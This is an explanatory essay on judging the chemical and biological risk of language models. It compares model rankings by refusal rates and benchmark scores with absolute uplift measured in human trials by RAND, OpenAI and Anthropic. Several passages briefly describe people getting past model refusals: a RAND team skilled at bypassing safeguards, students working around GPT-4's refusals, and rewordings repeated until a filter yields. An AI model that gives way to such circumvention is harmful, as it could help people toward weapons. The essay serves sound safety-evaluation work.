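# Judging the chemical and biological risk of language models: relative rankings or absolute uplift

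## What a ranking says and what uplift says

Large language models are programs that respond to written requests with text. Developers train them on enormous collections of writing, including scientific papers and textbooks, so they can answer questions in chemistry and biology. Some of those answers would be useful to a person making a weapon. Companies, governments and outside researchers have been trying since about 2023 to judge how much this matters. They usually treat it as part of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, though most of the debate is about chemistry and biology. They disagree about some of the facts, but much of the disagreement is about whether to measure how models compare with each other or how much further people get with a model than without one.

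In an interview soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made both a relative and an absolute judgement of risk. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk conducted the interview, which Lawfare published on 5 February 2025 as *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. Amodei said Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about bioweapons that people cannot find on Google or easily find in textbooks. DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", he said, because it had no blocks at all against producing such information. He then added that he did not think "today's models are literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next. He gave no scores and did not say which version of DeepSeek's model Anthropic had tested.

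The two remarks are consistent because "worst" compares DeepSeek's model with other models, whereas "not dangerous" compares all of the models with a level of harm that, in Amodei's judgment, none of them reaches. On his account, DeepSeek's model ranked last because it had no blocks. A model that never refuses may still know little, so the model most willing to answer isn't necessarily the most capable. Amodei again used an absolute test in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), where he called open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, a public good so long as they lack dangerous capabilities.

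### Order and amount

Most of this knowledge is dual-use, which means it serves legitimate research but could also serve an attack. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, told The Irish Times, for *Artificial intelligence* (2026), that the information behind a bioweapon is also the information behind an antidote or a vaccine. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says more generally that a model's capability is neutral in itself and becomes risky only through what somebody intends and does. A model's answers alone are therefore awkward evidence of risk, because a correct explanation of how a toxin acts on the body could have been given to a medical student revising for an exam or to someone starting to plan an attack.

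A relative ranking orders models by their scores on a shared test or by the share of hazardous prompts they answer, without testing users. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies this method to chemistry, treating higher accuracy on questions about hazardous chemistry as higher risk and a higher refusal rate (the share of prompts a model declines) as safer behaviour. On one set of hazardous prompts, Qwen-2.5-7b-instruct declined 31.1% and QwQ-32b declined 33.7%, so QwQ-32b ranks as very slightly safer. On a separate set of knowledge questions, all the leading models beat a human expert score of 43.3%, and the paper concludes from this that current models could be effectively lowering the barriers for attackers. That is a large inference, because the models answered the questions on their own, and whether barriers are lower depends on what people can do with the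 models' help.

An ordinal scale gives only the order of values, while a cardinal scale also gives meaning to the distances between them. A ranking of models by risk is ordinal, so even an accurate one can show which model is riskier without showing whether any of them is dangerous. Similarly, a diary might correctly record that Thursday was the warmest day of a week in January, but Thursday could still have been below freezing, and one would need a thermometer reading to find out.

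Refusal rates and test scores are at best ordinal measures of danger, meaning they can rank models but can't show how much more dangerous one is than another. This can be easy to miss because they are given as percentages. A model that answers 90% of hazardous prompts answers three times as many as one that answers 30%, but it isn't necessarily three times as dangerous, because some prompts may matter more than others, and some answers may be wrong or available in any university library.

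Absolute uplift measures how much more often, or how much better, people complete a task with the model than a comparison group does with a stated set of baseline tools. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) define it as the increase the model causes in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out CBRN misuse, relative to public tools alone. They argue that measuring this takes more than observing that a model can produce harmful text. An evaluator also has to decide who the users are, what they could have consulted instead, which tasks they attempt, how experts will score the results, and how large an effect must be to count. In their study, the comparison group had the internet and a traditional search engine.

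Some developers have built this idea into their safety policies. One policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets a capability threshold at "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools, enough for a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. The developer must strengthen its safeguards when a model reaches that threshold. A model that ranks last for safety in every comparison could still be below it, while the safest model of its generation could be above it.

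Uplift depends on what the model is compared with. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recalls that sceptics in 2023 thought all the necessary information was on Google, so language models gave no uplift over a search engine. He replies that Google always lacked certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how, and that by the end of 2023 models were already going beyond it for some steps. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, makes a different objection in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. He sees a stark difference between getting a synthesis by asking one question and hunting for the pieces oneself, probably without success. On his view, models could therefore provide uplift even if all the information is public.

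Leading organisations use "uplift" in conflicting ways, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). A RAND publication uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, and the UK AI Safety Institute uses it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next, which is a comparison between models. The paper proposes a template for uplift claims that specifies the population, the task, the kind of access to AI, the human outcome and how much the access changed it, the alternative used for comparison, and the period. If an author cannot supply these details, the claim probably goes beyond what the study found.

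### Two invented models

A model can rank as more dangerous than another yet provide less uplift. In a hypothetical example, 5% of people with little training succeed at a difficult laboratory task using only an internet search. Model A answers 90% of a fixed set of hazardous prompts and raises the success rate to 6%. Model B answers 30% of the same prompts and raises it to 12%.

| | Hazardous prompts answered | Success without a model | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio |
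|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 5% | 6% | 1 point | 1.2 |
| Model B | 30% | 5% | 12% | 7 points | 2.4 |

Model A is much riskier than model B when ranked by prompts answered, but B is riskier when measured by uplift. Of a thousand people, 50 would succeed with a search engine, 60 with A and 120 with B. This can happen if A answers freely but mostly tells people what the search would have told them, while B declines most prompts but helps at the few points where beginners get stuck.

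The last two columns both measure uplift, but they can mislead in different ways. If p is the success rate without the model and q is the rate with it, the difference is q − p and the uplift ratio is q ÷ p. The ratio doesn't show how high either rate is. Model B's ratio is 2.4 because success rose from 5% to 12%, which is 700 extra successes in ten thousand attempts. A rise from 0.05% to 0.12% would give the same ratio but only 7 extra successes. The difference doesn't show how many people could already do the task. A rise from 80% to 87% is also 7 points, but most people could succeed without the model, and it has changed little about who is capable.

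Whether uplift counts as too much can therefore depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Gupta and colleagues require an effect to be statistically significant and to cover at least a tenth of the scale. Several of their scales are probabilities from 0 to 100%, and on one of those Model B's 7-point increase would not meet the second condition, although B more than doubles the success rate. A rule that set the limit at a doubling would count it as too much. Neither rule is obviously right. If a single success would be a catastrophe, even a small difference matters once enough people try, so the number of people trying matters as much as either measure.

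In practice people often quote the ratio alone. Amodei writes in the same essay that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed models giving substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". Because of this, the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. He gives no starting rate in the passage, so a tripling could mean a rise from 10% to 30% or from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a New York Times analysis in September 2026, reports that the Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy considers the net effect of current chatbots on biosecurity risk "relatively limited". He and Amodei may disagree, but it is hard to say how much without a baseline rate, because a tripled chance can still be a limited risk if the chance was tiny to begin with.

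A ranking can also be correct and still of little use. Suppose four more invented models answer 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the hazardous prompts and raise success from 5% to 5.1%, 5.2%, 5.3% and 5.4%. The order by prompts answered matches the order by uplift. A headline could accurately call the worst of them the most dangerous model on the market, even though it adds only 4 successes per thousand attempts. Amodei's remarks of early 2025 describe roughly this situation. The opposite case is more worrying. If the four models raised success from 5% to 50%, 55%, 60% and 65%, the ranking would be the same, but even the model ranked safest would have multiplied the success rate by ten.

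There is some evidence that a model can give good answers without providing material uplift. In a study by Gupta and colleagues, in which 527 people drafted plans, expert reviewers rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological cases, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The comparison is imperfect because the two fields differ in their tasks and in how much a search engine helps. Nobody carried out any of the plans.

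### Text as one input

Besides information, an attacker needs materials, the practical skill to work with them, and a way to deliver the agent to victims. Failure at any of these can weaken or stop the attack. The cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a nerve agent, and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people by Transformer's count. Its method of dispersal was crude, and a more effective one could have killed hundreds, perhaps thousands. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* breaks the risk into separate stages, from the number of people with the resources and intent, through technical and operational success, to the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths.

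A language model contributes mainly text, but laboratory work is full of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. An experienced cook, for example, can hear when the oil in a pan is too hot but would struggle to describe that sound for a beginner. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of the field, identifies tacit knowledge as a key barrier that had kept models below the risk thresholds in developers' own assessments, though it notes modest improvements in troubleshooting. Amodei worries that models may help people past this barrier through conversation. He imagines a model guiding a person of average ability through a long process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer with a faulty computer. Unlike a printed protocol, a model can at least try to respond when something goes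 wrong. A test of what models know could understate their effect if he is right, but would overstate it if tacit knowledge remains a barrier.

People who accept all of this still disagree about which comparison should guide decisions. Some would rank models against one another by refusal rates or by scores on knowledge benchmarks (fixed sets of questions put to the model alone), because these tests are quick and treat every model alike. Others would measure absolute uplift in trials with human participants, because the harm depends on what people manage to do. A third group would assess a new model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of models people can already use. They argue that withholding the model prevents only this added risk.

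For the invented models above, this last comparison depends on which model was released first. If A is already available, people succeed 6% of the time before B is released, so B adds 6 points rather than 7. If B came out first, A adds nothing for anyone who can choose between them, even though it answers three times as many hazardous prompts as B.

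## The case for ranking models against one another

People who favour ranking models argue that evaluators can put the same questions to every model cheaply and within days, and that no other evaluation in use makes it so easy to compare results across companies and years. They can accept that a ranking doesn't show whether any of the models is dangerous. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight developers had published about biological risk and concluded that only benchmarks give results that are easy to compare over time and between companies. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

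Developers most often used three benchmarks: the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), parts of LAB-Bench, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). All three give a percentage score, but a percentage point can mean something quite different on each because their makers wrote and scored the questions differently.

### How the three tests work

WMDP, the oldest of these benchmarks, is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Li and colleagues counted 4,157 questions, but *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget selected knowledge, lists 3,668, with 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Because anyone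 can download the set, its writers left out the most sensitive knowledge and asked about closely related knowledge, such as what a person would have to learn first.

Random guessing gets about a quarter of these questions right. A model that can answer a share k of them and guesses the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4 on average. Yi-34B, an open-weights model from 2023, scored 76.3% on the biology questions, which by this formula means it could answer about 68% of them without guessing.

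Li and colleagues also checked whether WMDP is a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge. They had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. They tested two models on the withheld and public questions, before and after a procedure that removes knowledge from a model, and accuracy on the two sets was close each time. This is decent evidence that a model that does well on the public questions would do well on the sensitive ones. But both sets are quiz questions, so the comparison doesn't show that either set predicts what people can do with a model's help.

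The research organisation FutureHouse designed LAB-Bench to cover ordinary biology research, not to measure risk. In the part called ProtocolQA, models troubleshoot laboratory protocols that contain deliberate errors, choosing from a list of answers. For a new version of ProtocolQA, described in *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) asked experts to introduce an error, such as a changed incubation temperature, that would make the experiment fail unambiguously. The expert then described the failure and asked for its cause. The new version has 125 questions, and models must write their own answers.

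SecureBio's VCT has 322 questions, mostly about troubleshooting virology experiments, and many of them include images. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material and concentrated on dual-use methods. A question comes with a list of statements, between four and ten in the current version, and the model must pick out every true one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the company's first open-weights model with its rivals, gives the scoring rule as

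Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

where N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of true statements in question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set that the model picked. The term in the sum is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise. A model that finds three of four true statements gets nothing for that question.

This makes guessing almost useless, since four statements allow 16 different selections and ten allow 1,024. It also makes scores look low. Someone who judges each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, has a 0.8⁷, or about 21%, chance of getting the whole question right. At 90% accuracy per statement, the chance is about 48%. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while the best model that SecureBio had tested by April 2026 scored 52%. Under these simple assumptions, the model would be only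 about ten points better than the experts on individual statements, although its score is more than twice theirs.

### Scores in 2026

SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, with its biological content filter switched off. Reflection AI's report, dated November 2026, covers 13 open-weights models, including its own, Beam. Reflection AI used a revised VCT that SecureBio released in July, but ran only the 107 of its 279 questions that need no images. Both organisations also used three other SecureBio tests, which cover general molecular biology, human pathogens of particular concern, and advanced biology that few people know.

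| Test | GPT-5.5, pre-release (SecureBio, April) | Best of 13 open-weights models (Reflection AI, November) | Expert mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% (all 322 questions) | 56.4% (107 text-only questions, revised test) | 22.1% on the original test, 21.1% on the revised text-only set |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | 59.3% | 33% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 61% | 31% |
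| World-Class Biology | 53.2% | 47.9% | 14% |

A ranking is reliable only if the models answered the same questions. GPT-5.5 and the best open-weights model, GLM-5.2, answered different ones, so the first row doesn't show that GLM-5.2 knows more virology. In May 2026, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported scores of 55% to 61% on the VCT for the latest models, higher than any SecureBio had recorded on the full set a month earlier. But it didn't identify the models or the questions, so the scores may be for the text-only part.

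WMDP and the original LAB-Bench are less useful now. In June 2025, Ho and Berg already considered both largely saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could barely distinguish them. WMDP isn't among the four biology knowledge tests in Reflection AI's report. In a May 2026 preprint, Laurent and colleagues found that current models scored 26 to 46 points lower on the new LAB-Bench than on the original, depending on the model and the kind of task.

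### Reasons to compare

Nobody outside Anthropic could check Amodei's remark about DeepSeek's model, whereas anyone with access to a shared test could have run it on the same model and published the score. The VCT is fairly close to being a common standard of this kind. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks models' scores, uses it because the major developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

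Ranking models takes little work once somebody has written the questions. Reflection AI ran the 503 questions in its four knowledge tests three times on each of 13 models, which produced 19,617 answers without any human participants. When a new version of a model comes out, an evaluator can rerun the tests in a few days, whereas a human trial takes far longer.

Comparing models also removes some errors. Suppose two models know 60% and 40% of the answers, but the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions and both models lose credit on those. They would score 57% and 38%. Both scores are too low, but the order is right and the gap has shrunk only from 20 points to 19. The same is true of a confusing instruction or a badly drawn figure, as long as it affects every model about equally. Someone who only wants the order can therefore ignore many errors that would distort an estimate of how much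 a model knows.

Some errors affect models unequally and can distort a ranking. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns that scores can overstate ability when test questions resemble a model's training data. Companies train on different data, so this could raise one model above another that knows just as much. WMDP is especially exposed to this problem because its questions have been public since 2024. Refusals can also distort a knowledge ranking. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 declined more than 90% of the human-pathogen questions and did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers makes the model look ignorant, while leaving them out bases its score on a small and perhaps easier set of questions.

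Another argument is that rising scores give warning before anyone is hurt. The best VCT score was 35.4% in January 2025, according to *RMF Draft* (2025), an early safety policy from xAI, which makes the Grok models. Ho and Berg gave the highest score that June as 43.8%, for OpenAI's o3. TakeOverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 48%, and GPT-5.5 reached 52% the following April. This rise of nearly 17 points in 15 months was visible without waiting for an attack or even a trial. Hindustan Times reports that such results influenced developers' recent decisions to add safeguards.

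Benchmarks also let researchers avoid training people in hazardous work. The most direct way to show that a model helps people make a biological weapon would be to have them make part of one, and Hindustan Times notes that this would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Published laboratory trials have used benign agents instead, so they too measure a stand-in for the real task, though a closer one than benchmarks do. This weakens the common complaint that benchmarks measure only a stand-in.

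Public comparison may also pressure developers who do little testing. Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek as of June 2025. An outside organisation can run such evaluations without the companies' help, at least on models that are already available. SecureBio now runs a public dashboard of its scores that covers nine companies and more than three years.

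I't is less clear which way the pressure pushes.

A company that sells a model to biologists wants a high score on a biology test, and Laurent and colleagues hope their benchmark will help advance AI tools for research. The same table that embarrasses a developer for weak safeguards can therefore also advertise its model's skill. Public comparison would reward caution only if it showed safeguards alongside knowledge.

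### When every model beats the experts

Evaluators usually interpret a benchmark score by comparing it with the experts' score. This worked while some models scored above the experts and others below. On the human-pathogen test, all 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 48.3% and 61%, and the experts' score is 31%. A rule requiring stronger safeguards for any model that beats the experts would apply to all 13, so it couldn't help anyone choose between them.

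Percentiles have the same limit. SecureBio reports the share of human experts that a model outperforms. On the VCT, GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert who took the test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. A future model that answered 90% of the questions correctly would also be in the 100th percentile, although it would score far higher than either.

VCT scores can still separate models that beat the experts, because those models remain well below the maximum score. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was probably mistaken to describe the test as saturated once models passed the expert average, since the best score at the time was 43.8%. Even GPT-5.5 got almost half of the questions wrong.

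The differences at the top of a ranking, though, are often too small to matter. The five best models on the 100-question human-pathogen test scored within one point of each other. If two models differed on only 20 of those questions, with one right and the other wrong, chance would typically move the gap between them by four or five points on 100 new questions of the same kind. Running the same questions three times, as Reflection AI did, reduces the variation between runs but not the variation that comes from the choice of questions. It would be reasonable to treat these five models as level rather than call the first one the riskiest.

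Test-makers have responded to saturation by writing harder tests. These restore the differences between models, but their scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless someone runs the older models on the new questions. That is affordable for a benchmark, so I think of the problem as a nuisance more than a fatal objection.

 

Low scores are more informative than high ones. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Ho and Berg make a similar point about biological benchmarks in general. The tests are therefore best for identifying models too weak to be a concern, which a few years ago included most models. Leading models now score well on nearly all the tests, so the tests can seldom rule them out as a risk, and their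 high scores leave the level of risk unclear.

Comparing a model's score with the experts' average doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Virologists average 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) but can still do virology, because they have practical skills, colleagues and a laboratory. A model's score of 52% therefore can't be measuring what makes those virologists capable.

### Multiple choice and its alternatives

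Critics also object that multiple-choice scores overstate models' abilities, because choosing from a list is easier than working out an answer. The fall in scores on the new LAB-Bench supports this objection somewhat. Laurent and colleagues attribute the fall to more realistic tasks, including writing answers and finding information in files or databases. Because they changed several things at once, the fall doesn't show how much the answer format contributed.

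The objection applies well to WMDP, whose questions have four options and one right answer, but poorly to the VCT. Ho and Berg point out that models did worse on the VCT's format, which requires selecting every true statement, than when they wrote open answers to the same questions.

Written answers also bring back the problem of judgement, because somebody has to decide whether each one is good enough. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on requests from working scientists, describes how test-makers give up a clean answer key to get closer to real scientific work. For the advanced biology test, Reflection AI used a jury of three models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, and went by the majority. All three were also being ranked. They worked from an expert's marking guide, which should limit any favouritism but can't rule it out as an answer key would.

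### Which tests bear on weapons

Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about weapons risk than either WMDP or LAB-Bench. It is meant to test virologists' tacit knowledge, with questions whose answers people shouldn't be able to find online. Ho and Berg thought WMDP's questions were more like a science quiz, possibly because Li and colleagues wanted WMDP to test whether developers can remove knowledge from a model as well as to measure risk.

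Their criticism of ProtocolQA is more specific. A model scores points by finding an error planted in a public protocol, but an attacker could download the correct protocol. It is also unclear how closely planted errors resemble the ones people make in practice. Laurent and colleagues have since added some unpublished protocols, which weakens the first point, but the errors are still artificial.

Ho and Berg are sceptical of inferring uplift even from the VCT, noting that written tests leave out manual skill and access to equipment. They conclude that the evaluations they reviewed make the risk plausible but don't provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4, because the company could no longer rule the risk out. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio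 AI*, describe SecureBio's own shift from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

The three tests cover chemistry much less than biology. The VCT and LAB-Bench are both biology tests, so the only chemistry questions are the 408 in WMDP. A ranking based on the most informative of the three tests therefore doesn't compare models on chemical weapons.

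### Limits on scores and answer rates

If scores track risk, a developer could set a maximum and refuse to release a model that exceeds it. xAI came close to this in its draft of February 2025, which gave example limits of 15% on the VCT and 65% on WMDP's biology questions but left the real figures for a later version. Both examples were strict, since the best models already scored 35.4% on the VCT, and Li and colleagues had measured 65.5% on WMDP's biology questions for Zephyr-7B, a small open-weights model from 2023. A capable model could meet such limits only if its safeguards stopped it from answering, and the draft does list the limits alongside filters on users' questions and the model's replies. A score measured with safeguards in place depends on both the model's knowledge and how often it refuses to answer.

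In August 2025, xAI (2025) issued a fuller framework that promised "quantitative thresholds". For misuse, it set a limit on answers instead of test scores. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the limit as an answer rate of "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" and objects that xAI didn't say whether this included attempts to trick the model. This matters because a user who tried 14 rewordings of a forbidden request would more likely than not get an answer if each had an independent 5% chance of success. Whether a model meets the limit also depends on which queries the company chooses. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, but xAI measured this on its own prompts, so the result can't be used to rank Grok against other companies' models.

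The current framework, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026, is looser. It states the company "may utilize public and internal benchmarks" to measure dual-use capability and resistance to misuse, but its rules on CBRN risk and on accepting risk set no maximum score or answer rate. The version xAI (2025) published in December named WMDP as an example of a benchmark, and the current one does not. The final decision now rests on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", which may include studies with human participants. An outsider who knew Grok's VCT score could rank Grok against its rivals, but couldn't tell from the framework whether the score was too high for release.

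## The case for measuring absolute uplift

Someone planning a chemical or biological attack can already use search engines, textbooks and scientific papers. People who favour measuring absolute uplift argue that a language model matters only for what it adds to these sources. A test therefore needs human participants, including some who work without the model, to show what people can do with the other sources alone.

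In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) make this argument against the methods most developers use. Benchmarks don't involve people. When developers do involve people, they usually ask them to judge a model's answers. Google, for example, had experts check whether its models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions. Red-teamers, who play attackers and try to get dangerous text out of a model, tend to stop once they have it and seldom check whether a user could have acted on the text or found the same thing with a web search.

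Amodei's point about conversation is another reason to involve people, because a fixed set of questions can't show how the user affects what they get from a model. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) notes that models often give better information when a person rewords questions, corrects mistakes and follows up. But a beginner may not know what to ask, or may believe a wrong answer.

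Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) says that experts are the right comparison for a model's knowledge, but that its usefulness is better compared with that of the most easily accessible alternative, the internet. A 2023 classroom exercise, which Gupta and colleagues list among earlier work, lacked that comparison. Chatbots gave students relevant dual-use information, but no group attempted the exercise without a chatbot. The students might have found the same information by searching the internet.

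### How a trial works

Organisers first decide whose abilities to measure. Gupta and colleagues wanted people with a little scientific training. Their chemistry participants had to have completed at least one college-level course in the subject but not a degree. They reasoned that a complete beginner couldn't act on a model's instructions, while a trained chemist might not need them. A trial with these limits can't show how much the model helps a graduate chemist. Finding suitable people also takes a lot of work. The team invited more than 7,000 people and over 2,000 registered, but only 527 usable participants or teams remained after vetting.

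The organisers then decide at random who gets the model. If people could choose, the keener or better-trained ones might all end up in one group, and the organisers could mistake their advantage for an effect of the model. Random assignment evens out such differences in large groups, but much less reliably in groups of eight or ten.

A trial needs to state which tools the comparison group may use, and to enforce that limit. OpenAI told people in this group that using any generative AI, including the AI features of search engines, would disqualify them. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic measured success against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. A trial could instead give the comparison group an older language model, but it would measure only how much more the new model helps than the old one.

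The other group usually gets the same tools plus the model. Developers often remove the model's safeguards for the trial so that refusals don't hide its capabilities. The result then applies to someone who has got past the safeguards, and an ordinary customer might get much less help.

Since the participants can't make a weapon, in most trials they write a plan or answer questions in writing. Experts grade these without knowing who had the model. In Gupta and colleagues' study, staff removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" from the plans before grading. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security rated each plan, and another expert joined them if their scores were too far apart.

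Graders may still be able to guess who used a model, because models tend to write long, detailed answers. OpenAI warns that this could also distort completeness scores. Someone using only a search engine might find a detail, recognise that it matters and still not write it down, whereas a model would usually include it.

The organisers then compare the groups' average scores and apply a decision rule, which they should have fixed in advance. Ordinary statistical rules are designed to avoid false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues would give priority to avoiding missed dangers, because overlooking a dangerous model could do far more harm than worrying about a harmless one. They recommend recruiting enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would cause concern.

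Proponents of measuring absolute uplift also want the model to attempt the task alone. Suppose people score 20% without the model and 50% with it. If the model scores 50% by itself, the uplift is real, but the people are only passing on its work. If it scores 30% by itself, the people and the model together can do something neither could do alone, and testing only the model would miss much of the risk.

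### Two early studies

The research organisation RAND ran one of the first such trials, using models from the summer of 2023. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) divided researchers into 12 teams of three. They wrote four scenarios and gave each to three teams, one with only the internet and two that also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack.

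Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 to 9, discussed their disagreements and then scored them again. Mouton and colleagues multiplied a plan's biological and operational scores and took the square root to get its overall viability. A plan that scores 9 for operations and 1 for biology gets 3 overall, rather than the 5 an ordinary average would give. The lower score makes sense because an attack fails if either part fails.

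Plans written with a model averaged 3.30 and plans written without one averaged 3.52. The difference of 0.22 points wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), so chance alone would often produce a gap at least this large. None of the plans was good enough to support an effective attack. Mouton and colleagues concluded that language models could not then help people plan a biological attack.

The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The difference and its test statistic imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better with a model. A gain of 0.8 points is a tenth of the scale, so the result is compatible with no effect, somewhat lower scores or a noticeable benefit.

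The cells also differed greatly. Two extra cells with little experience of biology or language models came last and third from last of 15, even though they had a model. Another extra cell, skilled at bypassing models' safeguards, came first with 5.24. But Mouton and colleagues attribute that score to the cell's careful reading of the scientific literature, and its plan did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. They concluded that who was in a cell seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

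Safeguards affected the result too. RAND identifies the two models only as LLM A and LLM B, and LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to the internet. The trial therefore measured the help people got from models with safeguards, which may be less than the same models could give without them.

OpenAI's study of GPT-4, published as a blog post the same month, had more participants and shorter tasks. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone answered five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours.

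On a 10-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. The gains in completeness were 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI described these gains as at most a mild uplift and found none of them statistically significant. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals, so the results don't show that experts benefit more than students.

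The gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, partly because OpenAI made so many comparisons. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look significant by luck, so the Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% limit by the number of comparisons. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups of people, or 50 combinations. If the correction covered all of them, a result would have needed a p-value below 0.1%. OpenAI says in a footnote that the gain would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

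The study is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI acknowledged that, with 25 people in each group, it could detect only very large effects, and warned that false negatives could do much more harm than false positives in this kind of test. OpenAI kept the study small partly because more people learn about biological threats with every new trial.

### Anthropic's trials

A year later, Anthropic's trials produced much larger differences. For the Claude 4 models, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

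The comparison group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reports these results as uplift ratios of 1.70 and 2.53. Every participant still made at least one critical failure, an error that would stop the plan from working. Anthropic adds in its later blog post that plans written with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer of these failures than plans written with the internet alone.

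Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but the company thought it too close to rule out the need for stronger protections. No model could have reached 5 in this trial, because the comparison group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also set an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

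The ratio is also very uncertain. Anthropic reports the averages as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% without explaining the margins. If the margins show the uncertainty in each average, the true averages could be from 12% to 38% without Claude and from 50% to 76% with Opus 4. Those ranges don't overlap, so Opus 4 probably did help. But the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that runs from acceptable to alarming under Anthropic's limits.

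Changes in grading can also change the ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, taken from that model's system card. Anthropic reports 1.53 for the same model in the Claude 4 system card, after Deloitte updated its marking guide. Comparisons show whether a new model helps more than an old one only if both are graded with the same guide.

Anthropic also had biosecurity specialists at Deloitte question the Claude 4 models over three days. The specialists thought Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. The exercise had no comparison group, so it produced expert opinion about uplift rather than a measurement.

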